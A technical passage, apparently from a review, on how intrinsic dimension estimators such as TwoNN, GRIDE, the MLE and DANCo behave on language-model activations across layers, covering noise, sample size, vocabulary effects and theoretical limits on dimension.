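$$\mu_k = \frac{r_{2k}}{r_k}, \qquad f(\mu_k) = \frac{d\,(\mu_k^{\,d}-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu_k^{\,d(2k-1)+1}}$$

The constant $B(k,k)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. When $k$ is 1, the density is the same as TwoNN's. For larger $k$ there is no formula for the best $d$, so we search numerically for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable.

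The ball that reaches the $2k$-th neighbour contains twice as many points as the one that reaches the $k$-th, so it has roughly twice the volume and $2^{1/d}$ times the radius. The median ratio of the two radii is $2^{1/d}$ for every $k$, but the ratios vary less around it as $k$ grows, so each point gives a more precise estimate of the dimension. In ten dimensions, the middle 95% of the ratios run from 1.003 to 1.446 when $k$ is 1 and from about 1.05 to 1.10 when $k$ is 32. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) plots the distributions for several dimensions and shows that they overlap less as $k$ increases.

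The drawback is that the points must now be evenly spread over a larger region. With $k$ at 32, the density has to stay roughly constant out to the 64th neighbour, whereas TwoNN only needs this out to the second. Denti and colleagues themselves call GRIDE's requirement stricter, so it is misleading to say that GRIDE relaxes TwoNN's assumption of uniform density, as Cheng and colleagues and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) do. GRIDE adds the freedom to choose the size of the neighbourhood.

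### Choosing the neighbourhood scale

The dimension of a cloud of points can depend on how closely we look. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional at the scale of a centimetre, but at the scale of its fibres it is three-dimensional, because it has thickness. If it is tightly rolled, it looks three-dimensional again at the scale of the whole roll. We want a scale large enough to ignore the fibres and small enough to ignore the rolling.

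Facco and colleagues demonstrated this with 50,000 points on a plane, to which they added slight noise in 20 other directions. When they used all the points, the nearest neighbours were so close together that the noise affected the distances, and the estimate came out above two. They then took smaller random samples, which moved the neighbours further apart. At around 1,000 points the estimate levelled off at two, the dimension of the plane. In still smaller samples it eventually fell towards one, because two points always lie on a line.

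This search is called scale analysis, and the level stretch is called a plateau. An estimate that stays the same over a range of scales probably reflects the shape of the cloud, while one that keeps changing may reflect noise or curvature. Facco and colleagues also found a plateau in real data, a set of 1,032 handwritten 2s. Subsets of between 300 and 500 images gave a dimension of 13.4. The full set would have given a higher figure.

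Taking smaller samples makes the estimate less precise. With GRIDE, a researcher can keep all the points and increase $k$ instead. Cheng and colleagues computed the ID for $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, plotted the results for several layers, and picked by eye a $k$ where the curves were flat. They chose 32 for Pythia-6.9B on text from the Pile, 16 for another model on the novels, and 128 for Mistral-7B on the Pile. They used the same $k$ for every layer within each combination of model and text.

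Judging a plateau by eye is partly subjective, and the plateau may occur at different scales in different layers. Cheng and colleagues tested whether their choice of scale mattered by halving and doubling $k$. The curves kept their shape and the estimates changed very little, which is good evidence that the exact choice did not produce their peaks. If a study reports only one scale, readers can't tell whether its results depend on that choice.

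Instead of picking a single $k$ by hand, Schulte and Rügamer average six GRIDE estimates, with $k$ running from 1 to 32 in powers of two. This average includes the smallest scales, where noise distorts the estimates most. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes a method that automatically selects a neighbourhood size for each point.

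### Three quantities with the same name

So far, each point in the cloud has been the last token of a different prompt. Researchers also use "intrinsic dimension" for two other measurements, which use the same estimators on different points:

| Measurement | Points | Result at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Across prompts | The last token of each of many prompts | One number for the whole collection |
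| Within a prompt | Every token of a single prompt | One number for each prompt |
| Local (LID) | One answer and its nearest neighbours among other answers | One number for each answer |

Measuring intrinsic dimension across prompts describes how the model's summaries of different texts vary, while measuring it within a prompt describes how the tokens of a single text are arranged relative to each other. The within-prompt measurement needs long prompts, typically around 1,000 tokens, because a 20-token prompt would supply only 20 points.

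The intrinsic dimension (ID) across prompts and the ID within a single prompt can move in opposite directions. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of their texts, the ID across prompts fell in the middle layers. Shuffling the tokens of a single long prompt raises the peak of the ID within it. Two papers can therefore report opposite effects of shuffling without contradicting each other, if one measured the ID across prompts and the other measured it within a prompt.

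Other geometric measures also depend on whether the tokens come from different prompts or the same prompt. Schulte and Rügamer found that the average angle between the last tokens of different prompts barely changes from layer to layer, but they cite a study in which tokens from the same prompt point in increasingly similar directions as they pass through Llama. For choosing a probe layer, activations from different prompts are the natural ones to measure, since a probe's training set also has one activation per statement.

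Local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the MLE at one point, without averaging across points. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) computed the LID of individual answers from Llama-2 models to use as a sign of whether each answer was true. For each question set, they generated 2,000 answers, took each answer's last-token activation at one layer, and measured the distances from that activation to its 500 nearest neighbours.

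Yin and colleagues needed so many neighbours because they estimate the dimension at a single point, without averaging over many points to reduce the error. By Levina and Bickel's formula, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 24% of the dimension with 20 neighbours and 4.5% with 500. But 500 neighbours are a quarter of all the answers, and the density is unlikely to be constant over such a large part of the cloud. Yin and colleagues therefore tried a second version that repeats the estimate with different numbers of neighbours, fits a curve relating the estimate to the radius of the neighbourhood, and extends the curve to a radius of zero.

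Replacing the other 1,999 answers could also change an answer's LID, even though its own activation would stay the same.

### Software and sample sizes

Cheng and colleagues used DADApy, a free Python package described in *DADApy* (Glielmo, Macocco and colleagues, 2022), as did Schulte and Rügamer. The user loads the table of activations for a layer, calls `compute_distances` to find each point's nearest neighbours, and then calls `compute_id_2NN`, which returns the TwoNN estimate and its error. The package also includes GRIDE. DADApy can handle a million points on modest hardware because it stores distances only to each point's nearest neighbours.

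The number of stored neighbours must be set to at least $2k$ for GRIDE. Glielmo and colleagues' example script stores 100, which is enough for $k = 32$ but not for $k = 64$. Schulte and Rügamer kept the default limit of 64 neighbours for their scale analysis. To check a plateau at $k = 32$ by doubling $k$, one would have to raise that limit to 128.

Both groups used 10,000 activations for each estimate of the ID across prompts, which is a sensible sample size. If the assumptions hold, the random error of a TwoNN estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its value, or 10% with 100 points, 2.2% with 2,000 and 1% with 10,000. Comparing estimates from five separate samples, as in step 6, tests whether they are that stable. Cheng and colleagues needed only a few hours to collect the activations for each model and collection of texts, and about half an hour to estimate the dimensions.

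Estimates from different samples can agree closely and still be wrong, because they can all share the same bias. These estimators give values that are too low when the true dimension is high. A researcher can measure this error at a given sample size by generating points of known dimension and running the same code on them. Schulte and Rügamer did this with scikit-dimension, another free Python package, which can both generate such points and estimate their dimension. For each dimension they tested, they drew 20 samples of 5,000 points evenly from a ball and compared the estimates with the true dimension.

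## How noise, sample size and word choice change the estimate

In these simulations, Schulte and Rügamer found that both TwoNN and the MLE underestimate the true dimension, and that the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove the error. The number of coordinates made little difference to it, as the estimates stayed too low by about the same amount when they placed a 50-dimensional ball in larger and larger spaces.

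Unlike activations, the simulated points were evenly spread and had no noise. Noise usually raises the estimate, using too few passages can lower it, and word choice can do either.

### Why high dimensions come out too low

The estimators assume that each point has a small neighbourhood with data on every side, but in high dimensions, neighbourhoods are large. With 5,000 points in a 10-dimensional ball of radius 1, we have to go about 0.46 from the centre to find two of them. In 50 dimensions, we have to go about 0.86.

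Most points also lie near the edge of the cloud, because the outermost tenth of the radius of a 50-dimensional ball holds more than 99% of its volume. A neighbourhood around a point there extends into empty space, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than $r^d$ and the estimate is too low. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, likewise attribute low estimates to neighbourhoods that take up a sizeable part of the cloud.

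Collecting more data improves the estimate very slowly. In $d$ dimensions, we need $2^d$ times as many points to halve the distance to the nearest neighbour. That is about a thousand times as many in 10 dimensions and a million billion times as many in 50. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* notes that the number of points needed to explore a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

The error is already noticeable at the dimensions researchers report for language models. Yin and colleagues tested several estimators on 1,000 synthetic points with 4,096 coordinates each. The MLE gave 8.63 for a 10-dimensional sphere (14% too low) and 15.54 for a 20-dimensional set (22% too low), so the estimates differed by about 7 dimensions instead of 10.

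If underestimation were the only error, and if it depended only on the true dimension, it would flatten the peaks of an intrinsic dimension (ID) curve without moving them. Many researchers therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds and still compare layers. Schulte and Rügamer reply that such comparisons need a consistent bias. Their theorem that the true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer appears to rule this out.

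### Noise at small scales, curvature at large ones

Yin and colleagues also added noise to their synthetic points. In the table below, GeoMLE is the version of the MLE that extends the estimate to a neighbourhood of radius zero.

| Test set | True dimension | TwoNN | MLE | GeoMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 8.78 | 8.63 | 8.65 |
| Sphere with noise | 10 | 13.97 | 11.45 | 9.64 |
| "Norm" set | 20 | 17.54 | 15.54 | 20.33 |
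| "Norm" set with noise | 20 | 17.81 | 15.72 | 22.36 |

On the sphere, noise raised the TwoNN estimate by 59% and the MLE estimate by 33%. GeoMLE's estimate was more accurate with noise, but only because the noise offset some of the underestimation. Noise barely changed the TwoNN and MLE estimates for the 20-dimensional set. Yin and colleagues don't explain why. Its points may lie further apart, in which case noise of a given size would affect the estimates less.

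To see why TwoNN suffers most, suppose that noise alone would separate two otherwise identical points by a distance $s$. With thousands of coordinates, $s$ is nearly the same for every pair, and the distance we observe is roughly

$$r_{\text{obs}} \approx \sqrt{r^2 + s^2}$$

where $r$ is the distance without noise. Adding the same amount to both squared distances brings their ratio closer to one, which raises the estimate.

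In 10 dimensions, if the noise $s$ equals the distance to the first neighbour, the typical ratio drops from 1.072 to 1.037 and the estimate rises from 10 to about 19. The 32nd and 64th neighbours are further away, so the same noise changes their ratio less, and comparing them gives an estimate of about 15.

Noise in a language model's activations means slight variation in many directions, unrelated to the structure we want to measure. It differs from the measurement error in a brain recording, because a model normally produces the same activation each time it processes the same passage. If the noise is larger relative to the spacing of the points at some layers, the ID curve can rise there even though the underlying structure has the same dimension.

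Curvature matters more in larger neighbourhoods. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, explain that many estimators treat the surface around a point as flat, an approximation that gets worse further from the point. For example, at a distance $r$ from a point on a circle of radius $R$, the circle has bent away from the tangent line at that point by $r^2/2R$. This is 5% of $r$ when $r$ is a tenth of the radius, and 50% when $r$ equals the radius. The displacement from noise stays the same size at every distance, so its share of $r$ shrinks as the neighbourhood grows, while the share from the bend increases.

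In a scale analysis, an estimate that keeps falling as $k$ increases from its smallest values is a sign of noise. If it levels off and then drifts again at large $k$, curvature may be the cause. When noise and curvature are both strong, the estimate may never level off.

Adding points while keeping $k$ fixed can make the noise problem worse, as with Facco and colleagues' noisy plane. According to *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, some estimators converge on the true dimension when $k$ grows without limit while $k/N$, the share of the $N$ points in each neighbourhood, shrinks to zero. A researcher who goes from 1,000 passages to 10,000 should therefore raise $k$, but by less than a factor of ten.

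### Too few passages

Some studies replace neighbour distances with a spectral measure, which counts the straight directions that the activations spread along. A common one is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions (the principal components), it is

$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio is 3 for three directions with equal variance, and 2 for three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1. It describes the whole cloud of points at once and doesn't follow curves. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux describe a $d$-dimensional surface that winds through $2d$ straight directions and doesn't fit into a flat space with fewer dimensions. A neighbour-based estimate should be near $d$ for that surface, but the participation ratio can be nearly twice as large.

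Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out how far the participation ratio falls short when there are few inputs. With $P$ inputs and $Q$ coordinates, the uncorrected value roughly satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

provided that all three numbers are large and the activations have similar lengths. The uncorrected value can never exceed the number of inputs. The error arises because the usual calculation includes terms that pair an input, or a coordinate, with itself. Chun and colleagues leave those terms out.

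One test of the correction used a Llama 3 model with 4,096 coordinates and the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low at every layer. But it still rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards, as the corrected ratio did.

The overall shape probably survived because $1/P$ and $1/Q$ in the formula are the same at every layer, so the layer with the highest true value also has the highest uncorrected value. But the differences between layers shrink. With 48 sentences, true values of 50 and 100 would come out as about 24 and 32, so a doubling would look like an increase of a third. This fits the finding that the corrected curve showed detail that wasn't visible in the uncorrected one.

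Neighbour-based estimates have no such guarantee, so this result doesn't show that an ID curve from a small sample has the right shape. Chun and colleagues describe TwoNN as unaffected by sample size, but that holds only when noise and dimension are both low.

Chun and colleagues also adapted their method to small neighbourhoods. On noisy simulated data, it recovered the true local dimension, while TwoNN's estimate was well above it. But their noise correction compares two recordings of the same inputs, and running a passage through a language model twice produces identical activations, so the second run can't serve as the second recording.

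### Nouns, prepositions and the size of the vocabulary

The choice of final word can affect the estimate as much as any factor above. Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba. They took four-sentence passages from Wikipedia, cut each one off at a noun or preposition in the fourth sentence, and saved that word's activation at every layer. With 10,000 samples per class, nouns had a clearly higher ID than prepositions at nearly every layer. One possible explanation is that nouns have richer meanings.

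But the noun samples contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition samples only about 43. When Osman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, each in 400 different contexts, the prepositions had the higher ID instead.

The reversal happens because a word's activations in different contexts usually lie closer to each other than to those of other words. If a word has many samples, an activation's nearest neighbours come from the same word in other contexts, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. If each word has only a few samples, the neighbours have to come from other words, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged. Osman and colleagues call these the local and global regimes, respectively.

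The point where one regime gives way to the other can be worked out by counting. Suppose there are $N$ samples spread evenly over $n$ words, so that each word has $m = N/n$ samples. A point then has at most $m-1$ neighbours with the same final word. Osman and colleagues use GRIDE, and in their notation $k$ is the further of the two neighbours, so they compare distances to neighbours $k/2$ and $k$. (Denti and colleagues write the same pair as $k$ and $2k$.) There are three cases:

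- If $k < m$, both neighbours can be the same word as the point itself, and the estimate is local.
- If $k/2 < m \le k$, the nearer neighbour can be the same word but the further one cannot, and the estimate mixes the two regimes.
- If $k/2 \ge m$, both neighbours must be other words, and the estimate is global.

The change begins when $k = m$, and substituting $N/n$ for $m$ gives

$$n_{\text{transition}} = \frac{N}{k}$$

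For 10,000 samples and $k = 128$, this is about 78 words. The smallest possible share of a point's $k$ neighbours that are other words is $1-(m-1)/k$, or zero if that is negative. For some of the vocabulary sizes that Osman and colleagues tested, the formulas give:

| Different words | Samples per word | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | Minimum share of other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | Can be the same word | Can be the same word | 0% |
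| 50 | 200 | Can be the same word | Can be the same word | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | Can be the same word | Must be another word | 23% |
| 250 | 40 | Must be another word | Must be another word | 70% |
| 2,500 | 4 | Must be another word | Must be another word | 98% |

The original comparison used the same $k$. The 43 prepositions had about 233 samples each on average, so they were mostly in the local regime, while the nouns had fewer than four each and were in the global one. The two curves therefore measured different things. In the matched comparison both classes were local, so it shows that a typical preposition varies more with its context than a typical noun, but not which class has the more complex arrangement of words. Comparing 43 equally common prepositions in the global regime with 10,000 samples would require a $k$ of at least 466.

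Osman and colleagues tested the formula with eleven vocabularies, from a single noun to 10,000, and six values of $k$ from 16 to 512. When they plotted the estimates against $k/m$, the curves for all six values coincided and rose between $k/m = 1$ and $k/m = 2$, as the counting argument predicts without fitting anything to the data. The rise came at the predicted point in all eight models they tried, and also when they used the MLE or a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words.

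A larger vocabulary raises the ID in the global regime but lowers it in the local regime, perhaps because each word has fewer samples to show how it varies. The increase in the global regime shrinks as the vocabulary grows, and at $k = 512$ the curves for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost the same.

The argument depends on words forming separate clusters, and they do so less clearly in later layers. Osman and colleagues found that the share of a point's nearest $m-1$ neighbours with the same final word was close to 100% in the early and middle layers, but fell to between 20% and 40% by the last layers for the larger vocabularies. As a result, a vocabulary near the transition can be local in early layers and global in late ones. Its ID curve then has a sharp second peak near the end, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact. The broad peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes,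 so vocabulary size alone does not produce it. This supports layer-selection rules that use the main peak, but rules that use a late peak may be selecting the artefact.

In ordinary text, unlike in these experiments, some words are more common than others. If "the" ends 500 of 10,000 passages, its activations are in the local regime at $k = 128$, while a word that ends only one passage is in the global regime. A single ID estimate then combines both regimes.

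### Comparing true and false answers

The same problem can affect studies of truth. Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 correct and 2,000 wrong answers and estimates each group's ID at the last token, with $k = 64$. If the correct answers end in 20 different words, each word has 100 samples and the estimate is local. If the wrong answers end in 500, each has four and the estimate is global. The wrong answers will probably have the higher ID, even if the model represents truth and falsehood in the same way.

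Using TwoNN on 1,000 TriviaQA samples, Yin and colleagues estimated an ID of 15.45 for untruthful answers and 10.10 for truthful ones. That gap of 5.35 is about the same as the 5.19 that noise added to the estimate for the 10-dimensional sphere. A gap of this size isn't evidence about truth without checks for the effects of the final words and noise.

The estimates ranged from 6 to 30 depending on the settings, and for a given number of neighbours, larger datasets gave lower values. This is odd because more data brings neighbours closer, so noise and the high-dimensional bias should both have raised the estimates. Word counts might also explain this result, because more data means more samples per final word, which keeps more neighbourhoods inside a single word's cluster.

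Marks and Tegmark read the activation at the full stop, so every statement had the same final token. The activations could still cluster by the word before the full stop, such as the name of a country. Osman and colleagues expect other shared features, such as a technical subject, to create clusters too, and their formula can't predict the effect of those clusters.

Answer length matters because the ID changes over the course of an answer. When Yin and colleagues estimated it at successive positions, it dropped sharply near the end of the reference answers but not near the end of the model's wrong ones. If a length limit cuts off more answers in one group than in the other, that group's "last tokens" will more often come from the middle of an answer.

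*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) estimated the ID of about 173,000 texts individually, with one point per token. The ID rose with the variety of the vocabulary and fell when sentences repeated each other's words. It averaged about 8 for scientific prose and 10.5 for fiction and opinion. Text stuck in a loop had extremely low values, and disconnected fragments had extremely high ones. A wrong answer could therefore have an unusually low or high ID, depending on whether it is repetitive or disconnected. Estimates for short texts were so unstable that the study excluded everything under 150 tokens, which would rule out most answers to factual questions.

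These within-text results don't transfer directly to clouds with one token per answer, but in both kinds of study, the same final words should appear equally often in the true and false groups, and the groups should have similar lengths and subjects. Researchers can also shuffle the "true" and "false" labels among answers with the same final word and estimate the two IDs again. If the gap between the IDs is just as large, truth did not cause it.

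### Estimators calibrated by simulation

Some newer estimators build the simulation into the method to correct for the high-dimensional bias. DANCo, which Huang and colleagues extend, generates a reference sample for each candidate dimension, with as many points as the real data. It then picks the dimension whose sample is most similar to the data. The reference samples are as short of points as the data, so much of the bias cancels.

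DANCo estimates dimension from a ratio of neighbour distances and from the angles between the directions from a point to its neighbours. These angles vary less as the dimension rises. Combining the two helps because estimates from distances tend to be too low and estimates from angles tend to be too high.

Huang and colleagues tested DANCo on 24 simulated shapes. Its average error was 6.3%, compared with 11.1% for TwoNN and 18.8% for the MLE. But DANCo's distance ratio uses the nearest neighbour, which makes it sensitive to noise. With noise equal to 40% of the typical distance to the tenth neighbour, its error rose to 27.7%. Replacing that ratio with GRIDE's ratio of the tenth neighbour to the fifth reduced the error to 17.6%. On clean data, the original ratio had a lower error than GRIDE's, 6.8% compared with 9.4%.

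DANCo can also fail badly when some points lie much further from the centre of the cloud than others. Huang and colleagues took a 70-dimensional cloud and multiplied each point by a random factor, typically between about 0.8 and 1.3. This scaling does not change the dimension, but DANCo's estimate fell to 22.8. The random factors shifted the average angle between neighbours, and no reference sample had a matching average. A "profiled" version that ignores the average angle and compares only the spread gave 66.7.

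Huang and colleagues applied these methods to image-recognition networks, not language models. The profiled version with GRIDE's ratio, TwoNN and the MLE all gave curves that rose and then fell across the layers. But at the peak, the version that also matches the average angle gave an estimate 100 to 214 dimensions lower than the profiled one. The shape of a curve is therefore much more reliable than its height. Before using DANCo on a language model, a researcher should check how much the lengths of the centred activations vary at each layer.

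A good benchmark score is limited evidence that a dimension estimator will work well on a language model's activations. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* reports that settings tuned on standard test shapes often overfit them, so the best settings for a simulated sphere may work poorly on activations.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Source of error | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High true dimension | Estimates are too low on simulated points of known dimension | Use a calibrated estimator, or report the error found in simulation |
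| Noise | The estimate falls as $k$ rises from its smallest values | Use a larger $k$, on a plateau |
| Curvature | The estimate drifts again at large $k$ | Keep $k$ small relative to $N$ |
| Too few passages | The participation ratio rises as passages are added | Use the correction from Chun and colleagues |
| Vocabulary size | The estimate jumps near $k = N/n$, or a sharp late peak appears | Match final words and samples per word |
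| Answer length or repetition | The true-false gap shrinks once the groups match | Match lengths, remove duplicates and read finished answers |
| Uneven activation lengths | DANCo and its profiled version disagree | Use the profiled version |

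## Whether the curve across layers measures dimension at all

Correcting a dimension estimate for noise, sample size or vocabulary makes sense only if there is a true dimension for the estimate to match. Schulte and Rügamer argue that such corrections cannot make the intrinsic dimension (ID) curve track the true dimension. They prove that in most neural networks the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, but almost every published curve rises in the early layers.

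### Why a layer cannot raise the dimension

The proof needs an exact definition of dimension. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the share of all possible activations that lie within a distance $r$ of the point $x$. Like the number of neighbours, this share grows roughly as $r^d$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is the exponent $d$ when $r$ becomes vanishingly small:

$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

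In an evenly filled disc of radius 1, for example, 0.01 of the points lie within 0.1 of the centre, and $\log 0.01/\log 0.1 = 2$. The MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE all estimate this quantity. With unlimited data, their neighbourhoods would shrink to nothing and their estimates would approach it.

The proof also needs a limit on how far a layer can pull points apart. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number $L$ such that, for every pair of points,

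$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

The function may stretch distances, but never by more than a factor of $L$. Suppose that the points around $x$ have dimension $d$, so that the share within a small distance $\rho$ is about $c\rho^d$. After the layer, all of those points lie within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$. Writing $r$ for $L\rho$, the share within $r$ of $f(x)$ is therefore at least

$$c\left(\frac{r}{L}\right)^{d} = \frac{c}{L^{d}}\, r^{d}$$

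If the new dimension were higher than $d$, the share would shrink faster than $r^d$ and eventually drop below this lower bound. So the dimension can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise. The stretching factor $L$ changes only the constant in front, which doesn't affect the dimension in the limit as $r$ approaches zero.

Almost every component of a neural network is Lipschitz, including multiplication by weights, the usual activation functions, normalization and adding a layer's output to the residual stream. A chain of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the rising part of an ID curve can't reflect a rise in true dimension, and that the estimates therefore lack the consistent bias needed to compare layers.

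Data may fall into separate pieces, such as one for each kind of object in a set of photographs, but the theorem still applies to each piece. In ResNet-34, an image-recognition network, the estimated ID still rose when it was estimated separately for each kind of object.

Standard attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, which is all that a real model receives, but not if its inputs can grow without limit. Some models send each token to only a few of many alternative feed-forward parts, and their output can jump when the choice changes. This only slightly weakens the argument, because there are finitely many possible choices, the function is Lipschitz wherever the choice stays the same, and joining finitely many pieces does not create a dimension higher than that of the highest-dimensional piece.

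A more serious gap is that the theorem compares everything that enters a layer with everything that leaves it. In a language model, the activations of all the tokens enter, but a typical ID curve follows only the last one. Suppose prompts differ only in their first word, and that this word could vary smoothly along a line. Before any attention, the last token has the same vector in every prompt, so its cloud is a single point with dimension zero. Once attention has copied information from the first word, the cloud can be a line, with dimension one, even though the layer is Lipschitz. The theorem alone therefore can't rule out a true rise in a last-token curve. It applies most directly to image-recognition networks like ResNet-34, where researchers usually measure a layer's whole output.

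### Dimension zero at every layer

A second result from Schulte and Rügamer closes this gap for language models. A model has a finite vocabulary and every prompt has a finite length, so we could in principle list all possible prompts in numbered order. Each prompt gives one activation at a given layer and token position, so we could list the possible activations too. Any set of points that can be listed this way has dimension zero.

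Suppose that a particular activation $x$ occurs with probability $c > 0$. Every ball around $x$ contains $x$, so the ball's probability $\mu(B(x,r))$ is at least $c$. As the radius $r$ shrinks to zero, $\log \mu(B(x,r))$ stays finite while $\log r$ goes to minus infinity. Their ratio, whose limit defines the dimension at $x$, therefore goes to zero.

This holds at every layer and for every token, including the last. A perfect estimator of pointwise dimension would therefore return zero at every layer, which doesn't help in choosing one. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that future estimators should at least produce estimates that never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network, but they note that passing this test would not prove an estimator reliable. For language models, a program that always returned zero would pass the test and give the correct pointwise dimension.

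The result implies little about the distances researchers can observe. The millimetre marks on a ruler also form a set of dimension zero, but at any scale larger than a millimetre they look like a line. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token passages. A sample of 10,000 passages is far too small to reveal the gaps between possible activations.

Schulte and Rügamer do not extend the zero-dimension result to images. They regard the set of digital images, which is also finite, as a technical approximation to something continuous, because images can blend smoothly into one another in a way that words cannot. The distinction is reasonable, but by making it they concede that the strict definition is sometimes the wrong one to apply to stored data.

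### A thin strip that seems to gain a dimension

An estimate of dimension can rise while the true dimension stays the same. In an invented example, 1,000 points are scattered at random over a flat strip 1,000 mm long and 0.01 mm wide. The strip's true dimension is two. The average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.5 mm, and the strip's width can change a distance of that size by no more than 0.02%. The distance ratios are almost the same as for points on a line, so TwoNN would give an estimate of about one. If the strip were made much wider and the number of points stayed the same, the estimate would rise towards two, although the true dimension would not have changed.

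Now suppose that a layer keeps the length and multiplies the width by 100,000:

$$f(u,v) = (u,\; 100{,}000\,v)$$

The layer turns the strip into a square with sides of 1,000 mm. Nearest neighbours are now about 16 mm apart on average and lie in all directions, so TwoNN would estimate a dimension of about two. The layer is Lipschitz, with $L = 100{,}000$, so it can't have raised the true dimension. Its inverse is also Lipschitz, so it can't have lowered it either. The true dimension is therefore two both before and after the layer.

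The estimate can rise despite the theorem, because $L$ drops out of the proof only as $r$ approaches zero. At 0.5 mm, stretching by a factor of 100,000 matters a great deal. With enough data, the estimate for the original strip would approach its true dimension. At 2.5 million points, the nearest neighbour would be about 0.001 mm away, a tenth of the strip's width, and the estimate would be close to two.

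When data are noisy, a correct estimate of dimension may not be the most useful one. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space and added random noise to all three coordinates. TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.99. They count this as a failure because a single variable determines position along the spiral, so the dimension should be one. But 2.99 is almost exactly right by the definition of pointwise dimension, because the noise spreads the points in every direction. To get an estimate of one, a researcher has to measure at a scale larger than the noise. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* describes a dataset where GRIDE's estimate falls from almost three to one in this way as the neighbourhood grows.

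We can therefore treat the curve as an estimate, at a finite scale, of how many directions vary by amounts comparable to the distances between near neighbours. The theorem allows that number to rise. Huang and colleagues accept the theorem and use their layer curves to study the geometry of the activations instead of their true dimension. The experiments of Osman and colleagues also support this reading, because the neighbourhood scale and the number of samples per word were enough to predict where the estimate would jump.

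Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, tested whether the estimate responds to a known change in the data. They generated 17-word sentences from a template with 12 slots for content words. In one dataset they filled every slot independently, which gave 12 degrees of freedom. In the others they tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three degrees of freedom. The overall word frequencies stayed the same. At every layer of the trained models, datasets with more degrees of freedom had higher TwoNN estimates.

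The estimates ranked the datasets correctly but did not match their degrees of freedom. The estimates for the datasets with 12 and three degrees of freedom differed by around 25, rather than nine. The correct ranking is good evidence for using the estimate to compare datasets at one layer. It doesn't show that a difference between two layers is as easy to interpret, because the layers also differ in how they stretch the same data.

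### What changes when the curve rises

Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to find out what drives the curves. The distances between neighbouring last-token activations grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, the nearest neighbours moved away by about as much as the 32nd and 64th, so the ratios of their distances shrank towards one and the estimates rose. In later layers, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

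The lengths of the activations grow in a very similar pattern, which leads Schulte and Rügamer to suggest that the cloud's expansion is behind the ID curve. But expansion by the same factor in every direction can't change these estimates, which depend only on ratios of distances. Suppose that a typical point has its first neighbour at a distance of 1.00 and its second at 1.10. The median formula $d = \log 2/\log \mu$ then gives 7.3. Consider two ways in which a layer could increase the distances:

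| Change | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 7.3 |
| Multiply both by 3 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 1.10 | 7.3 |
| Add 1 to both | 2.00 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 14.2 |

A layer raises the estimate only if it increases small distances by a larger factor than big ones. It could do this by adding differences in directions where the activations had varied little, as the invented layer did to the strip. In a language model, this might happen when a layer adds context to the last token. Two passages with similar activations can have different contexts, and adding those contexts would push the activations apart in new directions.

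Other results also count against length as the explanation. In the language models, activations keep getting longer in the later layers while the ID estimates fall. In the image-recognition networks that Schulte and Rügamer tested, which are convolutional like ResNet-34, activations mostly get shorter with depth, yet the ID curve still rises at first. The number of coordinates can't be the cause in the language models, because it is 4,096 at every layer, and the average angle between activations hardly changes.

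Schulte and Rügamer recognise that expansion could be uniform or could favour certain directions. To tell these apart they turned to spectral entropy.

### Spectral entropy and RankMe

Spectral entropy measures how evenly the variance of a cloud is spread over perpendicular directions. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal component and $p_i$ its share of the total. Then

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

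The exponential $e^S$ is an effective number of directions. It equals ten when the variance is split equally among ten directions, and one when a single direction has all of it.

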